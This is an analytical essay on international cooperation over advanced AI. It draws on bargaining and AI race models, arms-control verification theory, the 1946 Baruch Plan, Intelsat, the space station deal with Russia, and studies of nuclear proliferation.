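*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both bargaining over an agreement and the problem of keeping it. In the model, two states first choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both are worse off while they have no agreement. Once one state gives in, they carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat.

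Fearon shows that when states care about the future, an agreement can be harder to reach, even though it is easier to enforce. A state that expects to live with the terms for decades has more to gain from holding out for better ones. Political scientists had generally expected states that cared about the future to cooperate more easily, because the threat of retaliation would deter cheating.

Let d be the difference in annual value between a state's preferred deal and its less preferred one, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. Let c1 and c2 be the two states' annual costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If the states do not settle at once, the average delay is

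d / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − d]).

Fearon gives an example in which d is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10% a year. The average delay is then one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. The average delay would be five years if the discount rate were 2%, or if both costs were 1 and the discount rate stayed at 10%. These delays come from the slowest outcome the model allows. In others, one side may give in immediately.

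In the model, states also agree faster when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. This supports a temporary AI treaty, like the one in MacAskill's plan, because states would have less reason to fight over terms they will soon renegotiate. The argument is weaker for a laggard that expects the leader to be much stronger by the time of the second treaty.

In Fearon's model, the state that loses less without an agreement can hold out longer, so it is more likely to get the deal it wants. When neither state knows how much the other would lose, a state proves that it can wait by holding out. This suggests that two governments may let talks on AI drag on even when both want an agreement, because neither believes what the other says about its willingness to walk away.

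Fearon's model allows only two deals and holds the states' costs constant while they bargain. He acknowledges that negotiators who can offer compromises may settle sooner, although delays can still occur when they don't know each other's costs. Assuming constant costs is a bigger problem for AI. If the leader's cost of having no agreement falls each year as its lead grows, the leader has even more reason to wait than in his model.

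His results on enforcement are more favourable to those who want verification first. If states think they could not detect or punish cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how monitoring could work, sign a vague agreement for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. A government that saw only vague declarations on AI might conclude that other states had no interest in limits, when the real obstacle was that they had no way to verify compliance with them. Research on inspection could then lead to serious negotiations even before any state had changed its mind about the danger of AI.

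The model also shows how quickly inspectors would have to find a violation. Let a be the annual gain from cheating while the other state complies, z the value of compliance and c the annual cost to the cheater once cooperation has ended. An agreement is enforceable if the discount rate multiplied by the delay before detection is at most ln[(a + c) / (a − z)], where ln is the natural logarithm. In an equal deal, with z at 0.5, c at 1 and a discount rate of 10%, the agreement survives a delay of almost seven years if cheating brings in 2 a year, but only about nine months if it brings in 20.

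Inspectors who arrive once a year would then probably be too late. The formula also assumes that the other state can punish the cheater once it finds out. If a secret training run produced a model that gave the cheater a decisive military advantage, the other state might be unable to punish it, so inspectors would have to catch the violation before training finished.

### Models of a race for AI

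The danger of a race depends on how much care the competitors take, but the bargaining models treat that danger as fixed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competitors choose their level of care in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest combination of ability and speed wins. The fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster for everyone. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe later studied races between states for risky technologies in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

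In the version where every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's behaviour depends on its lead, L, and on enmity, e, which is how much each team dislikes another team winning. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The leader's level of safety, s, is also the chance that its AI works without disaster.

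The second team could overtake the leader by lowering its own safety to just under s − L. Its expected payoff would then be about s − L, since a safe victory is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s from the leader's victory. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is higher than L / e. The leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and it can choose full safety if its lead is greater than the enmity.

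Both sides of the dispute can use this result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If allies pool their work and double the lead to 0.4, the leader chooses to be completely safe, as Brundage and MacAskill hope. But if the project alarms outsiders so much that enmity also doubles, to 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. If a thief copies the project's methods and cuts its lead to 0.1, with enmity still at 0.4, safety falls to 0.25. A joint project has to stay well ahead without raising enmity, and nothing in the model implies that it will do both.

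Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more information can make the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close together take more risks. An inspectorate that published each country's progress but had no power to limit it could therefore do harm. This is an argument against starting with transparency alone, but it is weaker once states have agreed on a limit. The model includes no such agreement, and it assumes that the race happens only once and that the teams cannot share the prize.

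*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) does allow for sharing. It models competing AI developers that can either deploy first or follow, and in which longer safety research makes success more likely. A developer starts to gain from rushing ahead of its rival once the value of AGI reaches

I / [(1 − 2S) × π],

where I is the cost of going first, S is the follower's share of the value and π is the probability that the system is safe.

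Suppose the cost is 10 and the probability is 0.8. If the follower gets 10% of the value, rushing becomes attractive when AGI is worth about 16. If the follower gets 40%, AGI must be worth 62.5. At 50%, nobody gains by going first. This is a strong argument for sharing the benefits of AI, if developers believe the winner will keep its promise to share. A joint project that gave each participant a fixed share before the race was over might be more convincing than such a promise.

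The harm from a disaster does not appear in this formula because the paper assumes that leader and follower would suffer equally. Fear of disaster therefore gives neither a reason to prefer following, though it may still stop a developer from entering the race. The formula also implies that making the technology safer lowers the value at which developers start to rush, an awkward result for safety research.

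The paper also considers deals in which two developers work together, for instance by pooling computing power, and split the additional value equally. If each developer's work is worth 50 alone and cooperation makes the total 20% larger, each gains 10. But every deal has its own costs, because the developers need legal agreements and some way to verify that both are complying. The equal split is a simplifying assumption, and a developer that was far ahead would probably ask for more.

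Other writers doubt that states gain from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but accept that a state might be right to race if it were certain that its opponent would.

Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2.5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Neither wants to race against a rival that is holding back. But each should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too, so each needs good evidence about the other's behaviour. A joint project would not help much with this problem unless both states belonged to it.

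### When inspection exposes secrets

Inspectors could provide that evidence, but they may also learn things that the inspected state has good reason to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state could arm secretly, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. For an agreement to hold, monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it learned.

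Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of detecting a violation to deter it, but any access that gives them more than a 40% chance would reveal valuable military secrets. No level of inspection would then be acceptable to both states. If engineers developed equipment that gave inspectors a 70% chance of detection without exposing the secrets, the states could agree on any level between 60% and 70%.

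Coe and Vaynman found evidence of the problem in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use their findings to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

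One hopeful result from Coe and Vaynman is that two states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating. With good enough monitoring, if one state cheated, the other would discover it at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would have lost nothing by signing. An appendix extends the main results to the case where both states can arm and be monitored.

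An AI agreement would only partly fit this reasoning. If its rival broke a temporary ceiling on training, a state could quickly scale its own training back up, but a state that had dismantled its data centres could not and would be worse off than if it had never signed. Negotiators who expect little trust should therefore begin with limits that are easier to reverse than a merger of the leading companies.

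The type of limit also affects how much inspectors have to see. Coe and Vaynman expect more intrusive inspections when a banned activity is small, quick or similar to civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the related difficulty of restraining a technology's military uses without giving up valuable civilian ones. An inspector could estimate a data centre's total computation without reading any code, but checking a limit on what a model can do might require access to the model and its training methods. Those are the secrets a developer would least like a rival to see, and the same data centre may also be running military work.

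A joint project reduces this problem among its members because they already share some of the secrets an inspector might discover and are less likely to use them against one another. This is one of the best reasons to expect that friendly states could start a joint project before a worldwide inspection system exists. But the project would put its members' most valuable secrets in one place, so the members would be more reluctant to admit inspectors from China.

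Supporters of oversight-first have to overcome that reluctance at the beginning, when relations between the rivals may be poor. But the balance between transparency and secrecy can change. Coe and Vaynman explain the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles partly by the superpowers' changing view of how much inspections would expose. In a later book, according to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Governments can't plan for such moments, but they could make better use of one if they had already developed inspection methods that protected their secrets.

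## Historical cases: atomic energy in 1946, satellites and the space station

In August 1945 the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. No other country had such weapons, and the United Nations was still being set up. Within a year, the United States formally offered to hand the most dangerous parts of the technology to an international authority, but the offer failed. Two later projects led by the United States were built: the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began in 1964, and the International Space Station, which Russia joined in the 1990s after promising to limit its missile exports.

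### The case for owning atomic energy jointly

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Another member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The result is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

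The consultants, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, started by looking for a good system of inspection. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), they concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard if governments went on running their own uranium plants. Making a bomb requires much of the same work as building a power station, so a government could legally get most of the way to a bomb, and its neighbours would have only its word that it would stop there.

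Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good people would want such a job. They also thought that suspicion would reinforce itself, since a government that feared cheating by others had a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own.

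The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and the plants that turned it into bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and research reactors under licence. Inspection would continue but be far simpler, because any dangerous plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. The Authority would be both a joint project and an oversight body, with a worldwide exclusivity clause. MAGIC is much closer to this design than to CERN.

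When the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, he added that the Authority had to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise it could not recognise misuse. He also wanted it to have the sole right to study atomic explosives (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). His point about recognising misuse may be the best argument from 1946 for putting a joint AI project first. Inspectors who have never trained a frontier model could miss a new method that needs much less computing power than they expect. An oversight body could hire people from AI companies instead, but their knowledge would go out of date within a few years.

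The rest of the argument applies less well to AI, because it depended on atomic energy requiring uranium. The consultants said that security would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI, and few companies can make them, but ordinary businesses everywhere use them.

The consultants wanted to spread the plants among countries so that no state would have most of them if the system collapsed. But Baruch warned that a country that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need only 12 months to make a bomb, while one starting from nothing might need several years. A government that seized a data centre holding a usable copy of a frontier model might be able to run it the same day.

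Later experience has also weakened the consultants' case against inspection. The IAEA inspects plants that remain under national control, and most countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons have kept the promise. But the consultants were planning for a harder case, a world in which nobody had the bomb and a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone else. Today that country would face states with thousands of warheads. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would be more like the case the consultants planned for, since a state that secretly went further might have no equal.

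### Who gives up what, and when

Governments disagreed over whether to control atomic energy through international ownership or through inspection. They also disagreed over whether controls should be working before the United States gave up its bombs. Either dispute could have been settled without the other, but they are easy to confuse because Washington and Moscow were at odds on both.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the American idea of stages to a November 1945 memorandum by Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator. Bush proposed starting with an exchange of scientific information, then moving to UN inspections, and finally turning the American bombs over to peaceful uses. A State Department version a month later allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. When Byrnes took the American proposal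 to Moscow that December, he left out key passages on stages. This upset President Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

| Proposal | Who would run the dangerous plants | First step | When the US would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | National governments, with UN inspection | Exchange of scientific information | At the last stage |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | An international authority | Control of raw materials | At a later stage, with no date |
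| Baruch, June 1946 | An international authority, as owner or manager | Survey of raw materials | Once controls and punishments were in force |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | National governments | Ban on atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Bush and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, both left the plants with national governments, but Gromyko wanted the bombs given up at the start of the process and Bush at the end. All three American plans had the bombs given up late, though they differed on who should own the plants.

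Barnard and colleagues deliberately set no date for ending bomb production. They wrote that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect how well it worked once complete. They also wanted the United States to be safe if the plan collapsed halfway, and noted that there would be production plants on American soil throughout the transition. A Soviet reader would have noticed this too. If one side can leave early with little to lose, the other has good reason to doubt that the plan will ever be completed, so the order of the steps probably mattered more to the plan's success than Barnard and colleagues acknowledged.

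The consultants admitted that the United States was taking a risk, because other governments could not judge the plan without some secret information. Acheson's committee estimated that this first disclosure might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year of a five-year effort to build the bomb. The United States would share more scientific knowledge when the Authority opened, then industrial methods, and finally the design of the bomb. The consultants also warned against too much caution, since an Authority that was told too little might never start working.

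Baruch made the plan tougher. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift penalties and said no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement. The United States would stop making bombs only when an agreed control system was operating and the punishments were set.

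His plan also put a survey of uranium near the beginning. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Soviet Union would have revealed closely guarded information, while the United States would have given up very little and could then have walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

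Gromyko answered five days after Baruch's speech. According to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, he proposed that states ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. His plan kept the Security Council veto. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed within three months in return for a promise it could not check.

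Most of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission sided with Washington on this point. According to draft findings of December 1946 (Wilson Center, 1946), a ban was an essential part of any system but could not protect anyone without a wider treaty on control. Defenders of the Soviet position replied, in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the Baruch Plan postponed everything essential by making abolition of the bomb depend on conditions that would be slow and difficult to meet.

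Both complaints were fair. The same argument could easily arise over AI. China might be asked to declare its data centres before the United States paused any training, or the United States might be asked to pause before anyone had inspected a Chinese data centre. It would be fairer for each side to give up something at every stage, but such an exchange is hard to design when one side has mostly capability to give up and the other has mostly secrets.

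The dispute over the veto had little practical importance. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, with or without the Security Council. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

### Whether another order could have worked

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one or two would probably not have saved the plan.

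After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. In its introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, the University of Maryland notes that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

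American support was also weak. Because the army had shrunk so much after the war, many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they were not very worried about an arms race. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

The monopoly on the bomb gave Washington less leverage than it expected. Byrnes had accepted Bush's plan after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. The United States had very few bombs, and kept the number so secret that in January 1946 one group of military planners assumed there were 196 when there were about seven. Some writers later wanted Washington to threaten to bomb the Soviet Union unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. But the American public was tired of war, and the air force did not know where most of the targets were. The Soviet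 Union could therefore refuse the plan and keep working on its own bomb.

Both governments therefore thought they could do well without a deal. In the bargaining models, this is when talks are most likely to drag on or fail. Coe and Vaynman's problem also arose, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several changes that might have made agreement possible, including Stalin's death in 1945, equal forces on the two sides, and leaders who were far more afraid of an arms race. They do not list a better sequence of steps, and they think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough.

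Some later evidence supports them. By January 1952 the Soviet delegation was proposing that a ban and strict international control take effect at the same time, according to an American government paper in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD. This removed much of the dispute about order, but there was still no agreement. One remaining difficulty was how far the control body could interfere. By then, though, the Soviet Union had its own bomb and the Korean War had begun, so the two attempts differed in much more than their order.

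The 1946 plan also relied on a technical fix that did not work. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that a country could run a power station on it but not easily make a bomb. They admitted that enough effort could undo this. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks of the report's publication, and Baruch told the UN that the public had overestimated it. Some AI proposals also depend on unproven technology, such as chips that can protect a full-sized model from the owners of the building that houses them. If the technology fails after the treaty is signed, the members may have shared something much more dangerous than they intended.

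Zaidi and Dafoe warn that atomic energy is a poor guide to AI in several respects. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, while companies lead in AI and use it throughout the economy. Like Afina and Lewis, they think the danger of a bomb was easier to see. Nuclear tests are also easier to detect from abroad. A state with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Most of these differences make agreement on AI harder. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought one difference made it easier, because the great powers had more in common and knew more about each other than in 1946. That looks less reassuring after several years of tightening export controls.

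### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in space but ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success and a satellite network that would reach poor countries before they turned to Moscow. A 1962 law created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other nations.

The joint project came first in that nobody waited for a general treaty on satellites before founding Intelsat. But satellites depended most on radio frequencies, which were already governed by international rules. The International Telecommunication Union had coordinated the use of radio for decades, and in 1963 its members set aside frequencies for communication in space, so Intelsat's founders did not have to solve that problem themselves. A joint AI project would have no comparable rules to rely on.

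The United States negotiated with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and left out the UN because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay talks there and that developing countries would demand one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The interim agreements were ready in August 1964, only two years after the American law.

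| | Interim terms, from 1964 | Definitive agreements, signed from 1971 and in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | About 60% at first, and never below half | Capped at 40% |
| Important decisions | US votes plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
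| Separate systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%, but these figures are slightly inconsistent. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. That would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%, just short of a majority. The quotas attached to the 1964 agreement gave the United States 61%, which would have fallen to 50.6%, still a majority.

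Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% of the votes between them. For an important decision the United States needed 12.5% from other members, so even with the support of all three it needed another four points from Europe. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions, but could not block them if all three countries voted with the United States. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

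The definitive agreements changed this a great deal. With 40% of the votes, the United States needed at least three other governors, and almost 27 more percentage points, to pass a measure by a two-thirds vote. It could block a two-thirds vote by itself, but all the governors except three could also pass a measure, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies on the board to be sure of blocking a measure. The agreements also created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

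The United States accepted this because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, a promise it made to get a quick agreement on favourable terms. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to settle for little at first and ask for more later. If an AI leader pulled further ahead before a temporary treaty ran out, its partners would need the first treaty to specify the later voting shares, and they would need some way to enforce them.

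Forethought argues that Intelsat brought major benefits to the United States and its allies, compared with the United States acting alone. The evidence that the United States benefited is good. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, and its Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. The US government also got a network that suited its foreign policy better than the likely alternative, which was a system built by the telephone company AT&T mainly for rich countries.

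Whether the allies gained by joining depends on what would have happened otherwise. They received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information, which was certainly better than having no part in an American government system. But Forethought itself thinks the likely alternative was AT&T. European post offices already owned transatlantic cables jointly with AT&T, and a commercial satellite system might have offered them similar joint ownership.

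Some allies were also unhappy with what they got. Members won contracts only if their price and quality were competitive, and American companies built the early satellites. In the early 1970s France and West Germany asked the United States to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie. The Americans agreed on condition that it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. Symphonie went up on an American rocket in December 1974, but the episode strengthened support for a European launcher, which became Ariane. Forethought's claim therefore seems right for the United States and for countries that mainly wanted a telephone connection, but more doubtful for France, which wanted a space industry of its own.

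The Symphonie dispute shows the risk of enforcing exclusivity clauses. The United States could enforce Intelsat's position because it controlled the only Western rockets able to launch the satellites, but using that control encouraged its partners to stop depending on it. A coalition that withheld chips from its own members could encourage them to do the same, although chipmaking equipment is probably harder to replace than a rocket.

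Intelsat shows that friendly governments can set up a large technical project quickly under American leadership, and that partners who start with little influence can sometimes gain more. It offers almost no evidence about how to control a dangerous technology. Intelsat could ignore its rival, Intersputnik, because Intersputnik did not make anyone's telephone calls less safe, whereas a rival project would be an AI coalition's main worry. Intelsat's members also had no need to check for secret satellites, and their armed forces ran separate systems.

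### The space station and missile exports

The third case comes closer to using a joint project as a reward for accepting rules. In 1988, the United States, Canada, Japan and members of the European Space Agency agreed to build a space station. Russia was not a partner and was also outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement begun in 1987 under which governments restrict exports of large missiles and the means to make them.

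In 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to produce them. The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles. Many engineers thought this unlikely, because such fuel has to be kept extremely cold and takes a long time to load. In May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

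The agreements came in quick succession in 1993. In July, Russia agreed to sell India complete engines but not the technology to make them. On 2 September, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a set of documents in Washington. In one, Russia committed to following the missile export guidelines. In another, the two governments set out a plan to cooperate on human spaceflight, beginning with American visits to the Russian station Mir and leading to a shared station. A third let Russia sell a limited number of commercial satellite launches. In December, the existing partners invited Russia to join the station, and it accepted that month.

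Under the statement on space cooperation, Russia was to receive $100 million in 1994 and $300 million more through 1997. NASA and the Russian Space Agency signed the $400 million contract in June 1994. The contract paid for real services, including time on Mir and early work for the new station, although people often describe the money as compensation for the Indian deal. Russia also kept part of its Indian business. Published values for the original deal vary so widely that it is hard to say whether the exchange left Russia better off.

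Russia needed the money badly because its space industry was close to collapse. The United States also had reasons to agree. The House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling the station in June 1993, and Russian experience of long missions made the station easier to defend. American officials also feared that unpaid Russian engineers would sell their skills to hostile states. The offer of a place on the station and the sanctions were under discussion in the same months, so it is impossible to tell how much each influenced Moscow.

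Russia largely kept its narrow promise on India. India received seven engines and spent years developing its own, which first flew successfully in January 2014. Russia became a full member of the missile regime in 1995. The broader aim was much less successful. By the late 1990s American officials had concluded that Russian companies and institutes were helping Iran build missiles. The United States sanctioned seven of them in July 1998 and three more in January 1999. Moscow denied approving the help. Even if that was true, the government's promise had not stopped others with the relevant knowledge from sharing it. This is a serious problem for AI, where companies hold most of the knowledge.

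By this time Washington could not easily withdraw the reward. In January 1998 Russia had signed the permanent agreement on the station as a full partner. The United States paid for the first module, Zarya, but a Russian company built it and Russia launched it that November. The station also needed a Russian module to house its first crews. Expelling Russia would have left the other partners with an unfinished station.

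Congress tried to restore some pressure on Russia with the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000. The law barred NASA from making certain extra payments to Russia for the station unless the president found that Moscow was working to stop the spread of weapons technology to Iran. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, only Russian Soyuz capsules could carry crews until the shuttle returned to flight, and NASA expected to depend on them again once the shuttle retired. In November 2005 Congress changed the law so that NASA could keep buying seats. From July 2011 until May 2020, American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft.

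In the formal models where a joint project holds an agreement together, members can withdraw the benefit with little harm to themselves. This was true of the space station in 1993 but not by about 2000, because Russia had become a supplier as well as a beneficiary. Satellite launches were easier to withhold because Washington could raise or hold back the quota, although the agreement that set it expired at the end of 2000. An AI coalition that wanted to keep its leverage over a new member would do better to sell it access to models month by month than to make it responsible for an essential part of the project.

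Mutual dependence is still useful for keeping rivals talking. The United States and Russia have kept running the station together since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though they then stopped cooperating on much else. But a project that neither can leave does not give either of them much power to enforce an unrelated rule.

### Limits of comparing three cases

These cases cannot show which order works better, because no two of them differ only in the order. The atomic authority was never set up. Intelsat had no dangerous technology to control, and the space station's founders asked only one late entrant to accept a rule, which did not concern the station. The cases also differ in how many states took part, whether a hostile power was among them, and how far ahead the United States was. With three cases and at least as many differences, almost any explanation would fit the results.

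The choice of cases also matters. Forethought studied Intelsat because it was looking for a model for an AGI project, and successful organisations are easier to find and admire than abandoned ones. Another writer might choose the European Launcher Development Organisation, whose joint rocket never put a satellite into orbit, or the nuclear-armed fleet that NATO countries planned to own jointly in the 1960s but then abandoned. Urenco, the European uranium company from which a Pakistani engineer took centrifuge designs, would make joint projects look even worse.

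Zaidi and Dafoe treat the atomic episode as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the result. So they put less weight on how it ended than on what people did along the way. They also rely mostly on American records, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. This makes their account of Washington's confusion better supported than their judgement that Moscow would have refused any plan.

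Particular decisions give somewhat better evidence. Wallace saw the problem with the uranium survey during the talks, so it was not invented later to explain their failure. The Europeans used the renegotiation they had insisted on in 1964 to gain more votes. Congress amended its law when NASA needed Soyuz seats. In each case, a government responded to who would be exposed or dependent at the next step, and AI negotiators will have the same reasons to ask who that would be. They may weigh the answers quite differently when the technology belongs to companies and changes every few months.

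## Whether sharing or pooling spreads dangerous capability

Supporters of joint-first expect a joint project to slow proliferation because thieves would face one well-guarded site instead of several weaker ones. Belfield, for example, would concentrate frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. If separate programmes closed, spies would also have fewer developers to approach. Critics reply that every partner adds people with access, who keep what they have learned when they leave. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises a similar worry about distributing models widely.

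Whether pooling reduces the risk of theft depends partly on how many more people could leak the model and whether the companies stop training their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to a thief in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 41%. Merging the companies into one equally secure project cuts this to 10%. But if nine founding states also send staff, and each delegation has a 5% chance of leaking the model, the total risk rises to about 43%. That is slightly higher than with five separate companies, and a thief would now get their combined work. If the companies also keep training their own models, the chance of at least one theft or leak rises to about 67%.

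The joint-first claim therefore holds only if the other projects close and the number of people with access stays small. A public laboratory that operates alongside the existing companies does not meet the first condition. The best records of how much partners leak come from nuclear technology.

### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even help that suppliers often consider innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, raised the risk. He concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

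In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied a narrower kind of help, "sensitive" assistance, which he defined as helping to design or build weapons, supplying significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or helping to build plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He did not count research reactors, power reactors or scientific exchanges. His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, 12 of which received sensitive help. He used a Cox proportional-hazards model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a state without nuclear weapons acquires them in a given year.

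Kroenig found that sensitive help raised a state's risk of acquiring weapons by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise be, after adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Without these adjustments, the estimate is almost 28 times, so part of the raw association came from other differences between recipients and non-recipients. The adjusted estimate is imprecise because only nine states acquired weapons in the period, and only three of those had received sensitive help. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 2.3 to 28 times.

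The comparison among the 18 states with weapons programmes is more informative, because all of them already had some interest in a bomb. Among these states, sensitive help raised the risk by 338%, with a range from just above no effect to about 17 times the risk.

In Kroenig's cases, written designs helped countries enrich uranium, but experienced people saved them much of the trial and error. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a metal cylinder at roughly the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often lose control of it. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq, by contrast, failed with several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before settling on another.

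Recipients of nuclear help also became suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The founders of a joint AI project would therefore have to worry about whom their partners might help in ten years, as well as what those partners intend.

However, nine of the 12 recipients, including Japan, Brazil and Taiwan, had not acquired a bomb by 2000. In his narrative, Kroenig describes Egypt as a state that never found substantial help, but he also lists it as a recipient of French assistance with plutonium extraction in 1980.

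Fuhrmann's claim about civilian help was more contentious. Four scholars, including Kroenig, debated his article with him in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Hymans (2011) argued almost the opposite of Fuhrmann, that civil nuclear cooperation may often seriously hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, equipment and advice, mostly in developing countries. A logistic regression on data from 1972 to 2000 found that states with more projects related to nuclear fuel and reactors were more likely to have weapons programmes. An increase from the average of 0.7 such projects to 4.1 raised the predicted chance that a typical state had a weapons programme in a given year from 0.14% to 0.75%. For a state with Iran's characteristics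 in 2000, the same increase raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

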